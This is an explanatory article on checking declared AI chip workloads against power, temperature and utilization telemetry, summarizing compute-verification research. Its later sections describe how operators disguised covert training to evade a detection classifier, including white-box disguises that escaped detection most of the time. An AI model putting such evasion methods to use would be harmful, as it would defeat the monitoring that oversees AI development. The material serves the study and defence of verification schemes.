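# Checking AI chips' power, temperature and utilization readings against declared workloads

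## What is being compared, and why?

An outsider can test what the owner of AI chips says about their workload by comparing that statement with power, temperature and utilization readings taken while the work ran. The chips are accelerators built for the arithmetic of AI models, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). Their current draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed change with the work, and instruments can record all of these changes.

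Suppose a company declares that all 20,000 accelerators in a data centre serve a chatbot, but only 15,000 do and the other 5,000 train a new model. The chatbot's users can't tell. Serving a chatbot is inference, which uses a model without changing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), whereas training changes them. If a treaty lets the company serve models but not train large ones, the 5,000 misdeclared accelerators are the ones that could violate it.

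The company is the operator, the party that runs the chips and declares what they do. The declared workload is what the operator says a chip or cluster is doing, including standing idle. The verifier checks this declaration without trusting the operator. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) sets the verifier the strict task of checking that the GPU runs the declared work and nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the operator a "Prover", which may be a private firm or a government. Its verifier may be a government body or a third party.

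The chatbot declaration is false about the kind of work, because the operator describes training as inference. A declaration can also be false about the amount, as when an operator admits to a training run but understates its size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines only this second case, and considers how many operations could have run beyond the declared number. A declaration can also be false about timing, as when chips declared idle run overnight, or when training runs in short stretches between hours of genuine inference. The hidden stretches in Kimpson's test recordings last from about five seconds to four minutes.

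Comparing chip readings with declared workloads cannot detect some violations. Baker and colleagues point out that an honest declaration can describe a breach, such as a deployment that lacked a required approval. Meters installed in declared data centres also cannot reveal data centres that were never declared.

### The nine readings

Telemetry means the readings a chip reports about itself. NVIDIA's chips report theirs through a software interface called the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector built on nine of these readings, collected once a second.

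| Reading | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | % | Share of recent time in which the chip was running at least one program |
| Memory utilization | % | Share of recent time in which the chip was reading or writing its own memory |
| Memory used | MB | How much of that memory programs have reserved |
| Power draw | W | Electrical power going into the card |
| Temperature | °C | How hot the chip is |
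| SM clock | MHz | Speed of the streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic |
| Memory clock | MHz | Speed at which the memory runs |
| PCIe traffic out | MB/s | Data the card sends over PCIe, the link that joins it to the rest of the server |
| PCIe traffic in | MB/s | Data the card receives over the same link |

"Utilization" has two meanings. A GPU utilization of 100% means that the chip was running a program throughout the sample. Other authors use the word for the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload reaches, which Baker and colleagues say ranges from below 1% to around 90%. A chip can therefore show high utilization in the first sense while using little of its arithmetic capacity.

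The nine readings leave out the traffic that accelerators exchange directly over NVIDIA's NVLink connections and the activity of the matrix-multiplication circuits, although other NVIDIA tools expose both. Rahman and Tajdari chose the nine because every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides them and because reading them does not measurably slow the work. A detailed profiler records far more, but the profiling scheme they compare with theirs adds 1,200% to 5,300% to running time. The nine readings also reveal nothing directly about the content of the work, such as weights, training data or code.

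Whose software collects the readings depends on who is under suspicion. If the suspect is a customer renting chips from a cloud company, the company controls the operating system, so its own software can poll NVML and the customer cannot easily interfere. If the suspect owns the machines, the readings reach the verifier through software that the suspect controls. Rahman and Tajdari treat both cases, but their results for the second hold only if the hardware stops the owner from altering the values or feeding in invented ones.

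### Three places to measure

That dependence on the operator's software is the main reason to measure elsewhere. The chip's own counters cover the widest range of quantities, nine at once, but Kimpson and colleagues object that they "read silicon the operator controls". Trusting the counters would require protected read paths and signed monitoring firmware, which Kimpson and colleagues say do not yet exist.

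A current probe is a sensor that clamps around a supply cable and measures the current without using the chip's software. Kimpson attached one to the auxiliary supply of a single NVIDIA H200 NVL and sampled it 199,808 times a second, compared with once a second for the NVML readings. The probe measured only current, and his set-up had no voltage channel from which to calculate power. Relying on the probe also means assuming that the operator cannot touch it.

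A meter can also sit farther from the chips, on a rack or on the supply to a whole building. Baker and colleagues think that a few standard electricity meters might cover an entire data centre, whereas measuring each chip precisely might mean redesigning servers to take thousands of small sensors. The cheaper option is less accurate because a building's supply also feeds ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, and the verifier has to estimate their power use and subtract it to find how much the accelerators use. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

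Outside sensors reduce the verifier's need to trust the operator, but they give the operator reason to worry that the verifier's device is a spying tool. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides vet, with limits on what the device can transmit, but concede that this would be hard to do.

### Why limits on training need the check

The idea grew out of proposals to restrict large training runs. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that regulators monitor computing to verify compliance with such restrictions. In the scheme later papers adopted from him, operators keep transcripts of their training runs, including saved copies of the weights, and a verifier re-runs short segments on trusted machines to check whether the results match.

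Re-running a declared workload can show that it took place, but not that nothing else did. Baker and colleagues use physical sensors to fill that gap, in a method they call compute accounting: measure how much computing the chips did in total, then check whether the declared work explains nearly all of it. In the chatbot case, the data centre has 43.2 million chip-hours to account for over ninety days. If the verifier confirms as much chatbot traffic as 15,000 busy chips would produce, 10.8 million chip-hours remain unexplained, the equivalent of 5,000 chips. The operator can reply that its chips served slowly, which might be true because arithmetic rates vary so widely. If training and inference produce different physical readings, those readings could help show whether the 5,000 unexplained chips behaved like half-idle servers or like chips in training.

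*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also arrives at the need for measurements such as power draw, by elimination. Once inspectors have located the chips and excluded those too weak to matter, they must still show that the rest are not taking part in a large training run. Switching the chips off would prove this, but would also stop every useful service they provide. Reading the code would prove it too, but would expose model weights and designs, which in some futures a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Measuring power draw and similar signals requires much less access.

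Scher and Thiergart were not optimistic about those measurements on their own. Training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic, so they guessed that a well-resourced state could make one resemble the other, for example by accepting training that ran 20% slower. They thought the method could become robust if an inspector first recorded a chip's power draw while reading the code it was running, and later compared new readings with that baseline. For near-term use, they had more confidence in limiting the bandwidth between small groups of chips, which would severely hamper a large training run but leave text inference mostly unaffected. Their doubts are best read as predictions, because they predate the experiments of 2026.

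Verification is easier when the target is a large training run. A former US rule set a threshold of 10^26 operations. An NVIDIA A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that rate, which Baker and colleagues say training commonly reaches, 10^26 operations take about 178 million chip-hours, or some 20,000 chips for a year. Newer chips need fewer hours, but still too many for anyone to conceal a run of this size in a few stray minutes of use. Small violations are easier to conceal, and Baker and colleagues expect analogue sensors to miss small-scale uses that fall within their margins of error. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a training run a rough proxy for danger, and they expect better algorithms to make smaller runs dangerous. Size is also harder to rely on when training is spread over many sites, because each site then looks innocuous.

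Checking what chips are doing has broad support, but using instruments to do it has less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight policy proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors. Four include both on-chip and off-chip verification, and the other four include neither.

The best-known legal precedent, US Executive Order 14110, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government from October 2023 until the White House rescinded the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold. These thresholds determine when duties begin, but not how anyone would check a developer's figures against the chips. In November 2026, Kimpson still wrote that agreements on AI compute "will need" methods of verification. Some jurisdiction may already require telemetry from operators, but proponents base their case for the check mainly on agreements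 that governments have yet to conclude.

### Error rates and signed reports

A check can miss training or wrongly flag permitted work, so one accuracy figure is not enough to judge it. The detection rate is the share of training recordings that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted recordings that it flags by mistake. In their basic test, pooled over nine GPU models, Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. At the same rates, a single round of readings in the data centre above would wrongly flag about 460 of the 15,000 honest chips. The verifier can move the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the check will then miss more training, and vice versa. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator hunting for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company would, because the cloud company could lose customers.

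A mismatch might also expose a chip that someone has tampered with. Attestation is a report signed with a key held in the chip, which lets a remote party check where the report came from and that nobody altered it. If the chip also uses secure boot, which is meant to let it run only approved system software, the remote party can use the report to check the chip's identity and firmware. But the report is only as reliable as the protections on the key and the boot process, and such protections have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's own count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in the security technologies of Intel and AMD.

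Suppose someone extracts a chip's key, or finds a flaw that lets altered firmware pass as the approved version. The signed report would look correct because the signature is genuine, but the current flowing into the chip would still depend on what its circuits do. If the approved firmware caps the chip's power and the supply cable carries well over that cap, measuring the cable would reveal a mismatch that checking signatures alone would miss. This is an inference from how attestation works, not a result from experiments on tampered chips. Physical measurements would also help only if the tampering changes something a sensor can detect. A stolen key would not change the current if the chip otherwise runs normally.

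## Why does training look different from inference?

Training and inference share much of their arithmetic but arrange it differently, which affects the readings. At any moment, a chip's speed is limited by one of three things: its arithmetic circuits, its memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between its memory and those circuits), or its communication with other chips. When arithmetic is the limit, the circuits are almost constantly busy and the chip usually draws close to its maximum power, which usually falls when the circuits run short of data.

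### One training iteration

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training iteration processes a batch of tokens in four phases.

In the forward pass, the model predicts every next token in the batch. Nearly all of the work is multiplying by matrices of weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters (its weights) needs about 2N operations per token. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) uses the same count to estimate how fast a chip can generate text. Because thousands of tokens pass through together, the chip can reuse each weight many times after fetching it from memory. Its speed is therefore limited by arithmetic, and it draws a lot of power.

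The backward pass computes the gradients, which show how much and in which direction to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. It needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the gradients of the weights. That adds 4N operations per token, for a total of 6N. Arithmetic still limits how fast the chip can work. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power of 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs about ten times a second. In their fine-tuning traces, the forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass as a longer stretch in which power varies more.

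For a model with 70 billion parameters, the forward pass takes 140 billion operations per token and the backward pass 280 billion, so training takes 420 billion. An NVIDIA H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it could train this model on at most about 2,350 tokens a second. A more realistic figure is half that. These counts leave out some of the operations in attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The number of omitted operations grows with the square of the text's length.

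In a large training run, different chips process different text and must then combine their gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. At two bytes each, the gradients of the 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 gigabytes, while a generated token takes only a few bytes. The bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart favour relies on this difference. Traffic between neighbouring chips isn't enough to identify training, though, because when a model is split across several chips, they also exchange intermediate results during inference.

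Power drops when chips stop their arithmetic to wait for gradients to travel between them. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of roughly a third, from 940–1,040 watts per chip during arithmetic to about 640 watts during communication. But healthy training runs of a 32.8-billion-parameter model on 16 chips stayed in the higher range, because the software sent gradients while the backward pass was still running. Sixteen chips worked at 99% of the efficiency of four, so a well-tuned run can hide the gradient exchange almost completely, at least at this small scale.

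Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on servers with four H100s each. The power swings between computing and communicating grew more pronounced as they went from two servers to sixteen. Their software also moved data between the GPUs and the servers' CPUs, which adds pauses that another set-up might avoid.

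The optimizer update then writes new values to the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, and training software usually adds a more precise copy of the weight itself. Kim and colleagues count a total of 16 bytes per parameter, including the gradient. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this comes to 1,120 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes of weights for inference. The update does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. It is also brief. In the B300 run, each chip held 32.8 gigabytes of this data. An H200 could read that much from its memory in about 7 milliseconds, while a whole iteration of the run took about 5 seconds. Readings taken once a second will usually miss the update, which is one reason to sample current much faster.

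The chips in a synchronous run go through these phases together, so their power tends to rise and fall together with each iteration. Power drops for longer when the run saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can restart. Kim and colleagues saved one about every 42 minutes, and power fell to about 190 watts per chip for up to two minutes. The drops are much more frequent in the traces of Wang and colleagues, whose default was to save after every four iterations, compared with every 500 in the B300 run.

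### Prefill and decode

Inference runs only the forward pass, with no backward pass, gradients or optimizer update. This takes 140 billion operations per token for the same model. Inference has two phases, which put very different loads on the chip.

During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It reuses each weight for many tokens, as in training, so arithmetic speed is the limit unless the prompt is short. During decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. It must fetch all the weights again for every new token, and if it is serving only one request, it uses each weight only once per fetch.

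A server with four H100s holding the 70-billion-parameter model can read its memory at a combined 13.4 terabytes a second, so reading the 140 gigabytes of weights takes about 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.035 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. At half its peak arithmetic speed, the server would process a 2,000-token prompt in about 0.14 seconds. Writing a 500-token answer would take about 5 seconds, although it needs only a quarter as many operations.

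During decode, memory traffic is heavy, but the matrix-multiplication circuits are much less active and power is lower than during prefill. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the same contrast on a different make of chip, AMD's MI300X. One cycle of their 8-billion-parameter model consisted of about one second of prefill and just over two seconds of decode, and power behaved very differently in each. They conclude that no single figure, whether average, median or peak power, is enough to characterize a workload.

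The contrast also depends on how many requests the server handles at once. A server that decodes for many users together can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. With B requests, the chip performs 2N × B operations for every 2N bytes of weights it reads, or B operations per byte. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so at around 295 simultaneous requests the arithmetic would take as long as fetching the weights. The true crossover is higher, because the chip must also read stored results for each request's earlier tokens (the KV cache), and combining requests doesn't reduce that reading. Operators have a strong reason to combine more requests, because energy per generated token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 when Wang and colleagues went from one request at a time to 256.

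### Why utilization misleads and temperature lags

GPU utilization doesn't show most of these differences, because a GPU counts as busy whether its program is multiplying matrices or waiting for memory or another chip.

Kim and colleagues found this out at some cost. Their training run had gone well for about five hours when one chip ran out of data a few iterations before the others. It moved on to saving the model, while the other fifteen waited for it to exchange gradients. All sixteen stayed stuck for three hours. Fifteen of them showed 100% utilization throughout, although training had stopped completely. Power had fallen to about 190 watts per chip, a fifth of its normal level. The team's readings for the different states of the run were:

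| Power per chip | GPU utilization | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 940–1,040 W | 100% on all chips | Arithmetic |
| About 640 W | 100% on all chips | Communication |
| About 575 W | 55–100%, uneven | Chips short of training data |
| 190–195 W | 0% on one chip | Checkpoint or deadlock |
| About 135 W | 0% on all chips | Idle |

Power readings can distinguish states that look the same in utilization readings, but they can't distinguish a deadlock from a checkpoint. To tell those two apart, the team had to check which chip had dropped to 0% utilization and whether the run recovered within about two minutes. The wattages apply only to B300s with similar firmware.

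Other counters measure the chip's work more directly. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, by Cankur, Austin and colleagues, uses two that would help here. One gives the share of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication circuits are active, and the other gives the share in which data moves to or from the chip's memory. During decode, the first should be low and the second high. A third counter, for activity in the chip's multiprocessors, is less useful because, like GPU utilization, it also counts work that has stalled while waiting for memory.

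Wang and colleagues warn that the power sensors built into A100s and H100s sample only part of the running time and may average readings over a window. The readings miss changes faster than a tenth of a second and can understate short spikes.

Temperature readings show even less detail. Nearly all the electrical power that enters a chip turns into heat, but the chip and its heat sink store some of that heat, so the temperature changes gradually after the power changes. If a chip gets about two-thirds of the way to its new temperature in ten seconds, a half-second dip in power would move the temperature only about 5% as far as a lasting dip of the same size. The pauses within an iteration therefore mostly disappear from the readings, but a two-minute checkpoint would still be visible. The same power also produces a higher temperature when the cooling air or water is warmer.

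Over longer periods, temperature is closely linked to power. Across 75,703 jobs on a US supercomputer, Cankur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between a job's average power and average temperature, compared with 0.78 between average utilization and average power. These averages don't show how quickly temperature responds, but they suggest that temperature is better for checking whether a power reading is plausible than for identifying the phases of training.

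### Inference that resembles training

Prefill is the hardest phase of inference to tell from training on power alone, because arithmetic speed limits both. On an ordinary server, decode soon follows prefill, and the alternation helps identify inference. But some operators send prefill to one group of chips and decode to another, an arrangement Wang and colleagues measured. With enough traffic, a chip in the prefill group can spend nearly all its time on prefill. It still runs no backward pass and exchanges no gradients, so the verifier would have to check for those.

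Large batches of inference cause a similar problem. The tests behind WattGPU covered 42 models on eight kinds of GPU. When an offline server received many requests at once and worked through them as fast as it could, assuming that each chip drew its full rated power gave a median error of only 4.4%. For servers that answered requests as they arrived, the same assumption was wrong by 190%, so a typical chip drew about a third of its rated power.

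That difference reflects how busy the servers were as much as the kind of work they were doing. Fadel Argerich and colleagues tested live serving at only two request rates, and the best fits were 20% of rated power for the lower rate and 60% for the higher one. Vercellino and colleagues put a heavier load on a live server rated at 3.52 kilowatts, including its ordinary processors, and its power draw levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at 25 requests a second. Beyond such a plateau, extra work mainly makes users wait longer.

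A busy inference server can draw more power than one in training. When Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate whole data centres, the one serving a language model peaked at 80% of its rated power, while the one running training and fine-tuning peaked at about 73%. High power therefore doesn't always mean training. But the comparison doesn't show that inference generally draws more, because the fine-tuning set-up was not very efficient, with one example per chip at a time, and Kim and colleagues' chips ran at 85% to 95% of their limit.

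A chip with low memory traffic doesn't necessarily draw high power either. On the supercomputer, jobs limited by memory tended to use more energy per GPU-hour than jobs limited by arithmetic. Most of those jobs were scientific computing rather than language models, and the arithmetic-limited ones used their chips much less steadily. Still, moving data takes energy too, and a chip can draw a lot of power without doing much arithmetic.

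A regular rhythm also doesn't prove that a chip is training. Wang and colleagues saw a regular rhythm during inference when they kept a fixed number of requests running. The requests started together and finished at about the same time, then new ones replaced them together, so the power trace repeated. Their test made this especially likely by forcing every answer to the same length. With sparse or bursty traffic, the chips fell idle between requests, and the spread between low and high power readings grew from about 20 watts to as much as 1,100 watts. This trace looks less like steady training, but a verifier who saw only the deep drops might mistake them for checkpoints.

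### Training that resembles inference

Some training lacks the features that make a large run stand out. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weights stay fixed and training changes only a small set of added ones. The backward pass must still carry the error through the whole model, but it can skip the gradients of the fixed weights. This reduces the count from 6N to roughly 4N operations per token, or 280 billion for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is still twice as many as inference uses.

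The other traces shrink much more. If the added weights number 1% of the original ones, the chips exchange 1.4 gigabytes of gradients instead of 140, and the optimizer works on about 11 gigabytes instead of 1,120. Both phases become harder to see. The fine-tuning run that Vercellino and colleagues measured used LoRA and still showed clear swings in power. But part of that pattern came from moving data to and from the ordinary processors, so other LoRA runs may not show the same pattern.

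Reinforcement learning goes further, because it contains inference. In the method that *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) examines, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the software compares their scores, and training then makes the better answers more likely. Each round has four stages:

1. The model generates the answers.
2. A further calculation finds how probable the model considered each token.
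3. Training changes the weights.
4. The software sends the new weights to the chips that generate text.

Suppose the second stage takes one forward pass and training uses each generated token once. For the 70-billion-parameter model, generation takes 140 billion operations per token, the probability calculation another 140 billion, and training 420 billion. Generation accounts for a fifth of the operations, but it can still take much of the time because decode uses the arithmetic circuits poorly.

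The clearest measurements come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which covers the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 language models. The first figure below is calculated from the energy and GPU-hours reported for the 32-billion-parameter model, after removing the allowances for other equipment and cooling. The rest are reported averages.

| Stage | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|
| Mid-training (continued training on 100 billion tokens) | About 670 W |
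| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 560–660 W |
| Direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 272–361 W |
| Reinforcement learning, chips that generate text | About 600 W |
| Reinforcement learning, chips that train | 130–220 W |

In one reinforcement learning project, the chips that generated text drew more power on average than the chips that changed the weights, the reverse of what is usually expected. The chips generating text drew nearly as much as chips in ordinary training. The chips changing the weights spent much of their time waiting for new text and drew little more than idle chips might. Averages can hide short bursts at full power, but a verifier who looked for training by searching for the hottest chips would still have picked the wrong group.

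A declaration of "inference" can be accurate for each generating chip, which uses a model without changing its weights, but false for the cluster as a whole, which is training a model. The verifier has to look beyond single chips to see this, for example at the fourth stage, when the generating chips receive new weights. If all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model are sent, that transfer is 140 gigabytes every round. An ordinary chatbot doesn't need new weights that often.

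## How well do a chip's own readings reveal training?

Researchers were recognizing programs from a supercomputer's electricity use several years before Shavit proposed monitoring AI training. They wanted to detect misuse, such as a 2014 case in which users mined digital currency on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert (*Catch Me If You Can*, 2020) recorded the current of a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory 120 times a second and fitted a classifier to tell ten scientific programs apart. It recognized three of them without error, but identified only 3% of the recordings of a fourth, whose current had no distinctive pattern. They did not study deliberate evasion.

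Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the approach on a single IBM server with meters at the wall socket (*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*). On a score that combines missed and mistaken identifications, they reached 98% when each program always ran the same way and about 85% in a second test, where the number of parallel processes varied. Both teams used ordinary processors rather than GPUs, and both classifiers chose from a short list of known programs. In similar work on managing GPU power, Jain and colleagues group workloads by how often and how far their power spikes above the chip's rated limit.

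Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used the chip's own readings instead of electricity meters. They collected seven readings, including utilization, memory use, temperature and power, from 3,430 labelled jobs on NVIDIA V100s, and tried to identify which of 26 neural-network designs each job used. Their best classifier was right 93% of the time with a minute of readings from the middle of a job, but only 83% of the time with the first minute, possibly because jobs load their data in much the same way whatever the network. Every labelled job was training, so the test showed that the readings could distinguish one network from another, but not whether they could distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari cite the paper as evidence that classifiers can separate AI from non-AI computing, which it did not test.

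### 1,404 short runs

Rahman (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Tajdari (University of Virginia) built the test that the supercomputer studies lacked. They recorded the nine NVML readings once a second during 1,404 runs totaling about 117 GPU-hours.

| Work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 | Image classifiers, GPT-2, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, LoRA |
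| Disguised training | 421 | Twenty families of strategies |
| Inference | 352 | Language models (264 runs), image classification, speech transcription |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle chips |

The nine GPU models range from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to NVIDIA's B200 with 192. Five of the data-centre models ran in servers with up to eight GPUs.

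The runs lasted less than three minutes each on average, and about 65 hours of wall-clock time in total. A program loads its model and reserves memory when it starts, so this startup phase takes up a much larger share of these recordings than of a training run that lasts for months. A classifier that relies on this phase might do worse if monitoring begins halfway through a run.

### From readings to features

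A 30-second window of nine readings contains 270 numbers. Rahman and Tajdari reduce each window to 166 summary values, called features, which they give to the classifier. Thirteen ordinary statistics for each reading, such as its mean, minimum and spread, make up 117 of the features. Most of the others describe rhythm, changes in memory use, or how two readings relate.

A chip in training might draw 700 watts for four seconds, drop to 400 watts for one second while it exchanges gradients, and then repeat the cycle. Its mean power would be (4 × 700 + 400) / 5 = 640 watts. An inference server could easily have the same mean, so the classifier also needs a measure of how regularly the power rises and falls.

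Autocorrelation provides one. It compares the power trace with a copy of itself shifted by k seconds:

r(k) = Σ (P(t) − P̄)(P(t+k) − P̄) / Σ (P(t) − P̄)²

Here P(t) is the power at second t and P̄ is the mean power in the window. In the example, a shift of five seconds lines up the drops, so r(5) is about 0.8, while a shift of one second pairs each drop with high power, so r(1) is about −0.2. Both values would be near zero for a trace that varies at random. Rahman and Tajdari calculate r for power, utilization and memory at shifts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds.

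Readings taken once a second cannot faithfully show a cycle shorter than two seconds. Each iteration in Kim and colleagues' training run took five seconds, which would be long enough to appear.

Another feature is the correlation between power and memory use. It is close to 1 if the two readings rise and fall together, and close to 0 if they vary independently. An operator who cuts the chip's power by the same fraction throughout lowers mean power but doesn't change this correlation.

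The classifier is a random forest made up of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether mean power exceeds 500 watts and then whether r(5) exceeds 0.6, to reach a classification. Each tree uses a different random selection of the examples and features, so the trees make different mistakes, and combining their classifications gives an estimated probability of training. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, was about eight percentage points less accurate. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that combinations of features carry information that single features lack.

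A verifier can't reliably identify training just from how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Training has a high ratio, but of 286 non-training set-ups tested on an H100 NVL, 101 fell within the range for training. In some of them, prefill had almost exactly the same ratio as training. The classifier therefore has to follow changes over time.

### New runs and new chips

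Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the runs into five groups, fitted the classifier to four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. All windows from one run stayed in the same group. This test produced their 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false-alarm rate, with an overall accuracy of 98.2%.

Longer recordings improved accuracy only slightly, from 98.15% with five-second windows to between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. The five readings in a five-second window are too few to show a slow rhythm, so much of the classifier's accuracy may come from how much power and memory the work uses, at least when the work resembles the examples it was trained on.

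The groups kept runs apart, but not workloads. If Rahman and Tajdari trained the same model on the same data in ten runs, the classifier could learn from some of those runs and be tested on others. The 98.2% therefore mostly measures how well the classifier recognizes new runs of familiar work. New workloads seem only slightly harder to recognize when they are undisguised, since average accuracy was still 97.6% when Rahman and Tajdari held out one whole workload at a time.

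A classifier's accuracy on an unfamiliar chip depends heavily on which chips its examples came from. When all the examples came from one data-centre model, accuracy on other data-centre models was consistently above 90%. When they came from one consumer model, accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%, which is worse than random guessing if training and other work are equally common. Laptop and data-centre chips differ so much in power and memory that a threshold fitted to one can be useless on the other.

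Pooling the examples nearly eliminated the problem. Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time, fitted the classifier to the other eight, and tested it on the missing one. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which they report 99.4% in the text and 99.80% in a table.

These results are encouraging for a verifier monitoring a newly released chip, but that task would be harder than the test. The pool contained two versions each of the A100 and H100, so leaving out one version still left a close relative. The B200 was the only data-centre model without one. Many of the workloads had also run on several GPU models, so the classifier could already have seen a new chip's workloads on other chips, whereas a real data centre could run new workloads on new chips. The tests covered only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, not AMD's or Huawei's GPUs or Google's AI chips.

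### Five rounds of disguise

An operator might alter training to hide it, so Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade detection. In each of five rounds, they designed new ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing classifier, and then fitted a new classifier to examples that included the disguises. They call this process hardening.

The table shows detection rates by broad class. The middle column is for a classifier fitted only to undisguised work. The last column is for a hardened classifier whose examples included work disguised in other ways, but not with the disguise being tested.

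| Class of disguise | Before hardening | Hardened, new disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: changing how the chip's utilization looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Round 2: using less memory or resembling non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Round 3: resembling inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Round 4: combined disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Round 4: disguises across several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
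| Round 5: designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

Before hardening, one disguise in the second round escaped detection completely. In all rounds, once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected every new run of that disguise. The last column matters more to a verifier, because an operator who invents a disguise won't supply examples of it.

Leaving one strategy out is a harder test than ordinary cross-validation because it removes every example of that strategy from the data the classifier learns from. If a disguise appears in 20 runs, the classifier in five-fold cross-validation learns from about 16 of them and only has to recognize the other four, which closely resemble them. If all 20 are left out, it has to rely on features that the disguise shares with other kinds of training. For one family in the first round, the detection rate was 100% with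 examples and 59.1% without them.

Detection of unseen disguises averaged 95.2% across the 18 families that didn't use knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% across all 20. These averages give every family equal weight, but an operator can test several disguises and use the one detected least often, so the lowest rates matter most. Ten of the 20 families had only one variant, so their rates may reveal little about how a small change to the disguise would affect detection.

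A long training run would give the verifier thousands of windows to check, so even a mediocre detection rate would soon catch the run if the classifier's misses were random. More monitoring will add little if a disguise removes the features the classifier relies on, because the classifier will then miss training in most windows for the same reason.

Even when the classifier had no examples of a held-out disguise, its features could still reflect what Rahman and Tajdari had learned from that disguise. After the third round, they added the correlation of power with memory and a measure of cumulative energy. After the fifth, they added features that track how memory use settles at the start of a run, in response to a disguise that had worked. A stricter test would use disguises that another team designed after Rahman and Tajdari had finalized the features.

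The role of cumulative energy is also unclear. The version they propose to deploy uses one random forest to decide whether the work is AI and another to decide whether AI work is training or inference. They describe the second as ignoring absolute levels and using only patterns over time. Yet they added cumulative energy in the round on training that resembles inference, and they expect it to become more important as other features fail.

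### When the operator knows the classifier

In the fifth round, the attacker could examine the fourth round's classifier and design disguises to exploit its weaknesses. The best of these escaped detection 94% of the time. Hardening the classifier helped unevenly. When Rahman and Tajdari held out one of the two families, the hardened classifier detected on average 87.4% of disguised full fine-tuning but only 42.6% of disguised LoRA, which leaves a weaker trace even without a disguise. The LoRA average is imprecise because it covers only three variants.

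Rahman and Tajdari describe this as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. But rival states might have to share the classifier. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the sensors, and a government would have the same reason to inspect the classifier before accepting an accusation based on it. Every operator under the agreement could then know how the classifier works, and the 43–87% range would be a better guide than the 95.2% average. However, a rule against large training runs could still work despite a weakness that mainly concerns LoRA on a single GPU.

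Disguise can also slow training. Some strategies in the fourth round left the chip idle for up to 95% of the time. If the chip trained at full speed for the remaining 5%, the same training would take 20 times as long. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such slowdowns make disguise economically unviable at the frontier. Their conclusion is plausible for the most wasteful strategies, but they leave how much white-box disguises reduce performance as a question for future work. A government with many chips and strategic motives might also accept slowdowns that a company would not.

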